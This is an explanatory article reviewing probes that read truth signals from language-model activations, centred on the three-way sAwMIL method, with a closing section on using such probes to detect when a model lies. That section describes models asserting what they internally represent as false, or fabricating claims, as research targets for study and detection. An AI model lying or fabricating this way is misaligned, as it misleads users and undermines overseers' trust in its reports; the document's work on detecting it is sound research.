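# The Trilemma of Truth: Probing Language Models for True, False and Neither

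## Two-way truth probes and the argument against them

While a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers that never appear in its output. Since 2022, researchers have trained small classifiers to predict from these numbers whether the text is true. They hope to catch cases where a model outputs a falsehood even though its internal state contains the right answer. Most of these classifiers allow only two answers, true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that classifiers also need a third answer, neither.

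Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad both work at Northeastern University, and Eliassi-Rad also works at the Santa Fe Institute. They posted the first version of the paper in June 2025, and it appears in the proceedings of EMNLP 2026, a large conference on natural language processing. Their central claim is that models carry a third signal, distinct from those for true and false, for statements that their knowledge (the information they retain from training) neither supports nor contradicts. They also argue that models don't represent falsehood as simply the opposite of truth, and that the common two-way classifiers find no direction that works reliably across subjects. Their replacement, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), sorts statements into true, false and neither.

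### Reading truth from activations

A language model splits a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia." into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3-8B, and each layer computes a new vector of numbers for each token. Each of these vectors is called an activation. Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the activation over "Riga" is computed without the country that follows, and only the activations over "Latvia" and the full stop can contain information about the whole claim.

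A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs some property of the text. Researchers run many sentences through the model, store the activations and fit the probe to them, leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum:

g(h) = h·θ + b

Here h is the activation, θ is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". The sigmoid function σ can turn the score into a number between 0 and 1.

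The weights θ also define a direction in activation space. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the hypothesis that a flat boundary in this space separates true from false statements, with the "truth direction" perpendicular to it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use "veracity" to mean whether a statement is true, false or neither, so θ is a veracity direction.

A probe can reach high accuracy by detecting a property that correlates with truth in the training sentences, rather than truth itself. Much of the dispute over truth probes is about which property a given probe detects.

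### A direction without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method meant to work where people cannot supply the right answers. CCS takes yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). One of the two texts is true and the other false, but CCS uses no labels indicating which.

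CCS takes the activation of the last token in each text. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply pick up the final word. It then fits a linear probe p that makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The left term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, which Burns and colleagues call a degenerate solution. The right term prevents this by penalizing the probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero. They also interpret the right term as the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false.

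A few pairs of values show what the loss does with ignorance.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

When the model has learned nothing about the subject of a question, an even split is the reasonable output, but it gives a loss of 0.25, while a confident guess in either direction gives a loss of zero. If the two numbers instead measure how much support each answer has, the reasonable output is low for both, and this gives the highest loss of the three.

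Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions with a well-defined answer. It did reasonably well on these, averaging 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. A fitted probe can still output 0.5 for a new question, because the loss applies only during training.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth, an older objection that does not depend on a third class. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words, a probe can output 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero.

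The proof shows that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. Their experiments test whether it does. In one, they added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts containing film reviews. They then trained 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights, on activations from Chinchilla-70B. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and a substantial number of the probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

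A less artificial test inserted the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, and the probes then followed Alice's opinion instead of the review. However, one instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. The probes may also have learned whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than Alice's beliefs.

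CCS found whatever stood out most in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes that, once it has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a different objection, that CCS builds in a two-way answer. They support this only by argument, and CCS is not among the six methods their experiments compare.

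### Directions from labelled statements

With labels, finding a direction is much simpler. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected plain statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", averaged the activations of the true ones (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), and took the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

For new statements of the same kind as its training data, the mean-difference probe uses the corrected score θᵀΣ⁻¹x. Here θ is the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements, x is the new statement's activation, and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. The correction reduces interference from features that overlap with the truth direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use this corrected form when they test the probe.

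The best argument for the mean-difference direction is an intervention experiment. Marks and Tegmark fitted the direction θ to city statements and their negations, then added it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while the model judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. This moved the model's answer 85% of the way to its answer for true statements. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, moved it 33% of the way.

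So the direction does affect the model's verdict, but this is weaker evidence about truth than it seems, because a mean-difference direction fitted to probable and improbable text that contained no factual claims moved the answer by 70%.

Negation was the other difficulty. Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", is opposite to the direction for statements with "not". A probe fitted to affirmative statements in those layers therefore labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and align in layers after that.

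Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, built a probe for this problem, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It works in a plane instead of along a line, and *Truth is Universal* reports such a plane in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. One direction in the plane, t_G, separates true from false whether or not a statement contains "not". The other, t_P, separates true from false among affirmative statements and does so in reverse among negated ones. Relative to the average for their topic, then, the four kinds of statement sit roughly here:

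- affirmative and true: t_G + t_P
- affirmative and false: −t_G − t_P
- negated and true: t_G − t_P
- negated and false: −t_G + t_P

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P. Its score for a true negated statement is (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P), which equals |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_P is longer than t_G, the score is negative and the probe is wrong. If they are equally long, the score is zero, and if t_G is longer, the score is positive and the probe is right. These three cases reproduce the progression from opposite to aligned directions.

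Later measurements in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) are consistent with this. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 of the truth-related variation in activations and t_G only about 0.1. Their shares then even out at about 0.33 each, and t_G dominates by the middle layers. The two-direction structure may therefore be a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it encodes truth. TTPD handles negation better than a single line does, but it still labels every statement either true or false.

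### True, false and neither

To make room for a third answer, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define all three relative to the model. Write φ for a statement, ¬φ for its negation and K for everything the model has retained from training. Then φ is

- **true** for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ,
- **false** if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ,
- **neither** if P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ.

The first version of the paper used a single threshold ζ, above 0.5 and at most 1. Separate thresholds allow a model to require more support to reject a statement than to accept it. If both thresholds are 0.8, a statement with support of 0.6 whose negation has support of 0.4 counts as neither true nor false.

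These definitions depend on what the model has learned, so a correct statement about a village that never appeared in the training data counts as neither. Since nobody can list what a model has retained, the experiments for this category use statements about invented places, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago", which no model can have learned.

In the published version, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad identify three flawed assumptions behind the earlier probes. The first version listed two more: that probe scores are calibrated probabilities and that every statement is either true or false.

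### Whether truth and falsehood share one axis

The assumption that truth and falsehood are two ends of one thing joins two claims, and they need separate treatment. One is about probability:

P(φ | K) = 1 − P(¬φ | K)

The other is about geometry, that a layer encodes truth and falsehood along a single line.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that the equation commits a probe to treating whatever it cannot confirm as false, but this does not follow. Ordinary probability theory requires the equation in every case, including complete ignorance, where true and false can each have a probability of 0.5. With thresholds of 0.8, a statement with those probabilities counts as neither, as the definitions require. The probe labels unconfirmed statements false only if it is also forced to choose between true and false at a threshold of 0.5.

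The paper's objection works better if P(φ | K) measures the amount of evidence for φ. A model with no evidence either way could then assign, say, 0.1 to both φ and its negation, and the two values would not add up to one. This reading is coherent, but it requires that the two values never add up to more than one, which the definitions do not state. Without that restriction, both values could pass their thresholds, and the same statement would be both true and false.

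The geometric claim is independent of the equation. The equation relates the scores of two texts, a statement and its negation, while the axis determines how a single activation is scored. A mean-difference probe fitted to affirmative statements in an early layer uses one axis but still breaks the equation, because "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia" both score high. A probe can also use several directions and satisfy the equation.

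Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cite two findings as evidence against a single axis. Bürger and colleagues found a two-dimensional plane, and Marks and Tegmark found different directions for affirmative and negated statements. Both findings show that one direction is not enough, but the extra direction has to do with negation, and true and false statements still lie at opposite ends of t_G. Neither finding shows that truth and falsehood have separate directions, a possibility that sAwMIL allows for by fitting a separate probe to each class.

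A single axis could separate three classes if false statements scored at one end, true statements at the other, and statements that are neither in between, with two cut-off points dividing them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether this holds for the mean-difference probe. They fitted the probe to true and false statements about city locations, using activations from layer 13 of Llama-3-8B. They then used conformal prediction on further true and false statements to find the range of scores in which each label is credible, and had the probe abstain in the gap between the ranges. Statements about invented cities should have fallen in that gap, but most fell in the "true" or "false" range.

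The Trilemma of Truth concludes that the probe relies on spurious proxies for truth. That may be right, but there is also a simpler explanation. The probe's direction depends only on the averages of true and false statements, so nothing in its construction determines where a third group will fall. Statements full of invented names differ from both groups in many ways, and any of those differences can shift them along the direction. The test is strong evidence against using a middle band on this direction, but it does not rule out that a band would work on another direction fitted with "neither" statements included.

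### Whether human labels stand for what the model knows

People label training statements by looking up whether they are true. The first version of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's paper gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo." A map shows that this is false, but nobody knows whether a given model has retained Bissau's location. If it has not, using the label "false" trains the probe on wrong information about the model. Farquhar and colleagues had already made this point about supervised methods, noting that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what knowledge a model contains.

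Marks and Tegmark took this into account by choosing statements about facts their models had very likely learned, using cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries. They also adapted an existing collection whose human labellers could answer "true", "false" or "neither", and kept only the true and false items. These choices make the labels more reliable but leave the probe's behaviour on unfamiliar material untested.

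Wrong labels may do little harm to a mean-difference direction. Suppose the model has no information about a fraction u of the true statements and the same fraction of the false ones. If its activations don't distinguish the true statements from the false ones among these unknown statements, their average activation is the same in both groups and cancels when the probe takes the difference. The result is (1 − u) times the difference for the known statements, which is a shorter vector in the same direction. But if the unknown statements are unevenly spread between the groups, for example because the true statements mention more obscure places than the false ones, θ tilts towards familiarity.

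The assumption also fits some probes better than others. CCS uses no labels to find its direction, although the first version of the paper lists it among the methods affected by the mismatch. CCS needs outside information only to decide which end of the direction means "true". sAwMIL uses labels and addresses the mismatch by dropping training tokens that weakly support the label.

### Whether the signal sits at the last token

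Most truth probes read only the activation over each statement's last token. Marks and Tegmark based this choice on an experiment. They gave the model a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and a true version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They then copied activations from the true version into the false one, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's answer shifted from FALSE towards TRUE.

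Three places in the prompt mattered: the city name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the end of the whole prompt, where the answer forms. The researchers chose the full stop, partly because activations over the last word sometimes clustered by that word, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

The pattern held in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it held for statements about cities but not for Spanish vocabulary. So the signal's position can change with the model and the subject, which supports the complaint that nobody knows where the signal is in advance.

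Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show that the mean-difference probe can fail when a text continues after the claim. They used it to score every token, including in texts where other words surround the claim. In one such text, the probe correctly indicated "false" at the full stop, then switched to "true", with a score of 0.95, at the final question mark. The probe also gave confident scores to tokens that come before the claim is complete, as in "The city of Tokyo is in".

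A probe trained only on final tokens can be expected to do badly on other tokens, so these errors are weak evidence about whether the full stop carries the signal in a simple sentence. They matter for ordinary text, where nobody marks the end of each claim. sAwMIL therefore takes all the tokens of a statement as input and learns which ones to use.

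## How sAwMIL classifies a statement

Learning which tokens to use is difficult because people label whole statements rather than individual tokens. For example, "The city of Riga is in Latvia." has the label "true", but "Riga" and the full stop have no labels of their own. Multiple-instance learning methods handle data like this, where several items share one label. sAwMIL combines one of these methods with conformal prediction, which allows the probe to abstain.

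### Bags of tokens

In multiple-instance learning, items are grouped into bags, and each bag has a single label. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise. The label doesn't show which items are positive. The approach began in biochemistry, where a molecule can take several shapes and counts as active if at least one of them binds to a target.

In sAwMIL, the items in a bag are the activations over one statement's tokens at one layer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train separate is-true, is-false and is-neither probes on them. For the is-true probe, true statements are positive bags, and false or neither statements are negative bags. If the words and the full stop count as one token each, the Riga statement is a bag of eight. Only "Latvia" and the full stop can carry information about the whole claim.

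The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) reports that the literature uses both "sparse" and "low witness rate" to describe bags with so few positive items. The simplest way to train on them is to copy the bag's label to every item, which would make "The" and "city" examples of truth. Bunescu and Mooney (2007), in *Multiple Instance Learning for Sparse Positive Bags*, tested this on a protein-interaction dataset they built, in which each positive bag had exactly one positive item. They scored each method by how often it ranked a positive bag above a negative one, where 50% is chance. Copying labels scored 57.4%, while sbMIL, one of their own methods, scored 88.0%.

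An older method, which averages each positive bag, did almost as well there, at 87.1%. But with half the data it fell to 54.1%, while sbMIL scored 67.7%. On three collections of animal photographs, sbMIL came first, though its lead over the best earlier method was not statistically significant. sAwMIL is a small modification of sbMIL.

### The three training stages

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that places its boundary where the gap between two classes is widest. Training penalizes every positive example that scores below +1 and every negative example that scores above −1.

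Stage 1 applies this requirement differently to the two kinds of bag. In a negative bag, every token is certainly negative, so each one has its own constraint:

θ·x + b ≤ −1

In a positive bag B with |B| tokens, only the average activation x̄ has a constraint:

θ·x̄ + b ≥ (2 − |B|)/|B|

The right-hand side is the average score of a bag in which one token scores +1 and all the others score −1. For the Riga statement, it is (1 − 7)/8 = −0.75. Requiring an average of +1 would mean assuming that all eight tokens are positive, an assumption Bunescu and Mooney considered too strong for sparse bags.

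Bunescu and Mooney point out that a bag can satisfy the weaker constraint even if all its scores are negative. For example, eight tokens that each score −0.5 would pass. The constraint also weakens as statements get longer. For 20 tokens, the required average is −0.9, barely above the −1 expected of negative tokens.

The two constraints work well together, however, when statements share their opening words. Suppose the training data also contains "The city of Riga is in Estonia." The two statements have identical activations over their first six tokens. The false statement is a negative bag for the is-true probe, which pushes those six scores to −1 or below, so they add up to at most −6 in the true statement as well. All eight scores in the true statement must add up to at least 8 × −0.75 = −6, so the scores for "Latvia" and the full stop must add up to at least zero. The probe therefore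 has to use those two activations to distinguish the true ending from the false one.

Stage 2 uses the fitted probe to score every token from every positive bag. It then sets a cut-off q, the (1 − η) quantile of these scores, so that a fraction η of the tokens reach it. A token keeps a positive label only if it reaches the cut-off and also lies in the actualized part of the statement, the words that complete the claim. All other tokens become negative examples. With invented scores and a cut-off of 0.5, the Riga statement might come out like this:

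| Token | Score | Reaches 0.5 | In actualized part | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | −1.1 | no | no | negative |
| city | −1.0 | no | no | negative |
| of | −1.0 | no | no | negative |
| Riga | −0.9 | no | no | negative |
| is | −1.0 | no | no | negative |
| in | 0.6 | yes | no | negative |
| Latvia | 0.9 | yes | yes | positive |
| . | 0.3 | no | yes | negative |

sbMIL has the same three stages as sAwMIL but labels tokens by the cut-off alone, so it would have made the token "in" a positive example. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe sAwMIL's relabelling rule as the only difference between the two methods.

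The cut-off applies to the tokens of all positive bags pooled together, so a statement can end up with no positive tokens. In sawmil, the software library for the method, η is 0.1 by default. With this setting, if a hundred true statements have eight tokens each, 80 of the 800 tokens reach the cut-off, so at least 20 statements contribute nothing to the positive class. The probe therefore does not have to learn a statement as an example of truth if nothing in its activations resembles the other true statements, as may happen when the model has not retained the fact.

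Stage 3 discards the bags and trains an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) on individual tokens with their new labels. The SVM's weights θ are the final veracity direction for that class.

### From three scores to three probabilities

The is-true, is-false and is-neither probes come from separate fits, so their scores are not on a common scale, and nothing prevents two of them from being positive for the same statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad combine them with softmax regression. Write s for the list of three scores. For each class k, the regression learns weights w and a constant c, and computes

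z_k = w_k·s + c_k

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither))

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the three add up to one. A whole statement gets the score of its highest-scoring token, a rule that Bunescu and Mooney also used for bags. Suppose the result for the Riga statement is 0.80 for true, 0.15 for false and 0.05 for neither. The rest of the calculation uses these invented numbers.

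The paper defines "neither" as an absence of support, so a statement could be classified as neither whenever its is-true and is-false scores are both low. sAwMIL instead trains an is-neither probe to detect a signal in the activations, which the definitions do not require. If models have no such signal, the probe may still succeed by detecting another property of the invented statements, such as the odd spelling of their names. The relabelling rule does little to prevent this. In "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago", it excludes "Staakess" from the positive examples but allows "Soldovadago", another invented name.

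### From probabilities to a label or an abstention

A classifier that gives a label a probability of 0.80 may not be right 80% of the time, so conformal prediction doesn't rely on the number itself. It compares the new case with a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training, and returns every label whose support is not unusually weak compared with those examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the resulting sets contain the correct label at a chosen rate however poor the classifier is, although a poor classifier produces useless sets.

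sAwMIL measures how badly a label y is supported with a nonconformity score:

(1 − (p_y − highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

The score is near 0 when the label is far ahead of the other labels and near 1 when it is far behind the leading one. For the Riga statement, "true" leads by 0.65 and scores 0.175. "False" trails by 0.65 and scores 0.825, and "neither" trails by 0.75 and scores 0.875.

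Each calibration statement also has a score for its correct label. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of calibration scores that are at least as high as the label's own score, with one added to both the count and the total. A label enters the prediction set if its p-value is above α, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set at 0.1. Their calibration sets contain between 1,327 and 1,628 statements, but an invented set of 99 makes the arithmetic easier.

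| Candidate label | Nonconformity score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.175 | 39 | 40/100 = 0.40 | yes |
| false | 0.825 | 4 | 5/100 = 0.05 | no |
| neither | 0.875 | 2 | 3/100 = 0.03 | no |

The set contains one label, so the probe outputs "true". It abstains if the set is empty or contains several labels. For example, with probabilities of 0.48 for "true", 0.46 for "false" and 0.06 for "neither", "true" would score 0.49 and "false" 0.51. If 12 calibration scores were at least 0.49 and 11 were at least 0.51, the p-values would be 0.13 and 0.12, and the set would include both labels. If the probe had done better on the calibration statements, so that only five scores were at least 0.49 and all five were also at least 0.51, both p-values would be 0.06 and the set would exclude both labels.

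An abstention differs from the answer "neither", which is one of the three classes and has its own probe and training examples. An abstention means that the probe does not assign the statement to any of the three classes.

The choice of α also largely determines how often an accurate probe abstains. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, with n calibration statements, the set contains the correct label at a rate between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For the 1,398 calibration statements about cities, that is between 90% and 90.1%, so about one set in ten lacks the correct label, however good the probe is. If a probe's top label is right 99% of the time, only about 1% of the calibration scores reach 0.5. Any label other than the top one scores at least 0.5, so no set can contain two labels. Sets with a wrong label can make up at most one percentage point of the 10% that lack the correct one. The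 rest are empty, so this probe abstains on about 9% of statements.

### sAwMIL against the paper's own demands

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier probes for treating human labels as a record of what the model knows. sAwMIL still starts from human labels, and Stage 2 corrects them only in positive bags. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Bissau is in Congo. The statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labelled "false", so it is a positive bag for the is-false probe. Its tokens probably score low on that probe, so relabelling removes them from the positive class. But the same statement is a negative bag for the is-true probe, so all its tokens remain negative examples through all three stages, although the model's activations represent the claim as true.

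The is-neither probe has a similar problem with real but obscure places. Half of the 1,400 cities in the dataset are a random sample from outside the 700 largest, and some have little more than 30,000 inhabitants. If a model has learned nothing about one of these cities, statements about its location are "neither" by the paper's definition. But they are labeled "true" or "false", so the probe is trained on them as negative bags. It therefore learns to separate invented places from all real ones, even those the model doesn't know.

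The calibration labels come from people too, so the 90% guarantee is about matching the dataset's answers. If the model believed that Bissau was in Congo and the probe correctly detected this, the probe's answer of "true" would count as an error. A guarantee about the model's beliefs would require already knowing whether the model treats each calibration statement as true, false or neither, which is what the probe is supposed to detect.

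sAwMIL pools the calibration scores of all three classes, so the guarantee is also an average over all statements. If the classes were equally common, sets that contained the correct label for 99% of true statements, 99% of false ones and only 72% of neither statements would still meet the 90% target. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a variant that guarantees the rate for each class separately, which would suit sAwMIL because the main claim made for it concerns the neither class.

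Finally, the guarantee holds only if calibration and test statements are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and a new statement could equally well have been one of the calibration statements. A random split of one dataset roughly satisfies this condition. If a probe is calibrated on cities and then applied to medicines, the condition fails, and the probe's sets may contain the correct label much less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction can help to identify statements from a different distribution than the calibration data, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest, but only if those statements get unusual scores. This is not guaranteed, and in their own test, the mean-difference probe did not abstain on most statements about invented cities.

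The paper criticizes methods that assume in advance where the signal is, but the criticism also applies to sAwMIL's training, because the relabelling rule needs someone to mark the actualized part of every training statement. In the Riga example, the marks reduce the candidates from eight tokens to two before the cut-off has any effect. They are easy to produce for sentences built from a template, where the country always comes last. The finished probe can score text without marks, but training it on ordinary prose would require someone to find the point at which each claim becomes complete.

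## Truth probes and lie detection

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not test sAwMIL on lies. They gave sixteen language models statements they had assembled, and did not prompt or train the models to deceive. They recommend the probe for auditing and editing what a model has learned, a more modest use than detecting lies.

### Truth, represented truth and lying

Lie detection involves three questions that are easy to confuse:

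- Is the statement true?
- Does the model represent it as true?
- Does the model assert something it represents as false in order to mislead?

A model can output a false statement that it represents as true, which is a mistake rather than a lie. For example, a model might tell a user that Bissau, the capital of Guinea-Bissau, is in Congo because it wrongly learned this.

A map can show whether a claim about Bissau's location is true, and a truth probe is meant to measure how the model represents that claim, but neither shows whether the model is trying to mislead. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2024) avoids having to establish intent by defining a lie as a false statement that a model outputs when it has an incentive to do so, although it demonstrably "knows" the truth.

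A third class would help with the question of what the model represents. If a three-way probe worked as intended, its labels for a model's own assertions would mean roughly this:

| The model represents its assertion as | What the assertion probably is |
|---|---|
| true | sincere, though possibly mistaken |
| false | a candidate lie |
| neither | closer to fabrication |

Suppose a model has learned that zolpidem treats insomnia but tells a user, "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina", which it represents as false. It also says, "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Both names are invented, so the model has no information for or against the claim. A two-way probe has to call the Alostat claim true or false. If it outputs "false", the model appears to be lying, just as it does about zolpidem. If it outputs "true", a fabrication passes as a sincere belief. When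 Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the mean-difference probe on invented cities, most of the statements fell in its "true" or "false" range, even though it could abstain.

The distinction matters because fabrication calls for training a model to respond that it doesn't know, while a lie calls for finding out why the model's output didn't reflect what it had learned.

An assertion labelled "false" is only a possible lie. A model may assert something it represents as false because it is writing a villain's dialogue or giving an example of a common mistake. An assertion labelled "neither" can also be deceptive, for example if a model invents a source to win an argument.

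### The philosophical objection and the reply to it

Two years before sAwMIL appeared, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) questioned whether truth probes detect anything like belief in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt an earlier supervised probe, a small neural network trained on labelled statements, for the 33-billion-parameter model LLaMA-30b. At the last layer, a probe trained on other topics classified scientific facts with 82.6% accuracy, but its accuracy on negated versions of such facts was 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

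CCS, which uses no labels, did no better, at 50% to 57%. Its average output at the last layer was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, because it had learned to detect the word "not".

More training data might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann's main argument would still apply. A supervised probe learns whatever predicts its labels, and researchers can only label statements when they are sure whether they are true. Almost all the true statements in such a dataset are also commonly believed or easy to verify online, so the probe could learn to detect "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" instead of "true". A lie detector is most useful where people don't know the answer, and there a true statement may be neither commonly believed nor easy to verify.

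A probe for "true and commonly believed" can be just as logically consistent as a probe for truth, so checking a probe's outputs for consistency doesn't show which of the two it tracks. The CCS loss can't single out truth for the same reason.

The third class doesn't remove this difficulty either. People commonly believe that Riga is in Latvia, would reject the claim that it is in Estonia, and have no opinion about where Staakess is. A probe that detected common opinion could therefore get all three of sAwMIL's classes right.

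Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that even an accurate probe's output is not necessarily what the model believes. They imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster makes accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but these forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares according to his original predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information from a model's activations even if the model uses that information differently or not at all.

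The Trilemma of Truth adopts the philosopher Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

A probe's accuracy shows only that a model's activations contain information about truth. Intervention experiments test whether the model uses that information. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's verdicts by adding a truth direction to its activations, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that shifting activations along sAwMIL's is-true direction had different effects on correct and random sentence endings. These results are evidence that models use such directions when judging or completing statements. For lie detection, the directions would also have to help determine what a model tells someone.

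Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an empirical question whether language models have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text.

Probe builders have mostly responded to the failure on negation. *Truth is Universal* accepts that finding and explains it by the two-direction structure behind TTPD. In 52 scenarios where a model itself generates lies after some preliminary context, TTPD detected the lies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

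This is good evidence that a probe trained on simple statements can work on a model's own output. But in scenarios built around lies, a probe can detect lying just by detecting falsehood, so the result doesn't show that TTPD can tell a lie from an honest mistake. Even with 95% accuracy, most alarms would also be false if lies were rare enough. If 10,000 assertions included ten lies, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both lies and honest assertions would catch nine or ten lies and raise about 500 false alarms.

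In a forum discussion of the paper, the researchers acknowledged that their general truth direction may be a combination of other features, and that ruling this out would require tests on many more kinds of text.

### How far the truth boundary moves

One way to test whether a probe has found something stable is to change the definition of "true" in its training data. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), including Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, did this with sAwMIL in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*.

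The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, using activations from 16 models. They then moved one kind of "neither" statement into the "true" class, retrained the probe and counted how many true test statements received a different label. They did this with statements about invented names, as in the original experiments, and with statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". As a control, they used random activations that corresponded to no text.

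A later version of the study covers 21 models and adds invented names whose letter patterns imitate the fictional ones. The table gives the percentage of true statements whose label changed, with the first version's figure before the slash and the later version's after it. The later figures are the sum of changes in both directions.

| Moved into the "true" class | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
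| Invented names | 4.8 / 4.3 | 12.2 / 8.6 | 40.6 / 15.0 |
| Invented names with fiction-like spelling | – / 3.3 | – / 5.4 | – / 10.5 |
| Fiction | 1.1 / 4.3 | 1.3 / 5.9 | 8.2 / 12.3 |
| Only statements true within their fiction | 1.0 / 3.4 | 1.3 / 3.9 | 5.8 / 9.9 |
| Random activations | 2.8 / 2.6 | 4.2 / 4.3 | 7.3 / 7.8 |

In the first version, invented names had by far the largest effect. For word definitions, the retrained probes no longer classified 32.7% of the true statements as true, and the new boundary was often nearly perpendicular to the old one. Dies and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity. In their account, models have seen Gotham City in training and represent it as a recognizable kind of fiction, whereas a statement about an invented city resembles a factual claim about something the model has no knowledge of.

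The later figures weaken that explanation, because invented names and fiction now have the same effect for cities, and the gap for words has shrunk from about 32 percentage points to less than three. Spelling also seems to matter. The models assign similarly low probabilities to both sets of invented names, but the set with fiction-like spelling changes fewer labels in all three subjects. This fits the objection that sAwMIL's "neither" class partly reflects odd names.

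The number of statements moved may also matter, because a larger group should pull the boundary further. The first version moved 1,752 statements about invented cities into the "true" class but only 700 about fictional ones.

Some of the changes in labels may also come from the probe rather than the model. When the researchers repeated the test with a mean-difference probe, moving random activations into the "true" class caused the probe to stop labeling 32% of true statements about cities and 73% of those about words as true. They treat this as a weakness of that probe. sAwMIL's labels change much less, but those changes could also come from the probe.

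The result for words is the most worrying one for lie detection. Even by the later figures, about one true definition in seven changed its label because of a decision about how to classify nonsense words. Anyone using the probe to accuse a model of lying would need to show that the verdict didn't depend on such a decision.

### Instructions and harder statements

People usually give language models instructions, and many of the claims that matter require some working out. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* examines both issues. It trains logistic-regression probes on the last token at every layer of four small chat models, and reports mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It measures AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round.

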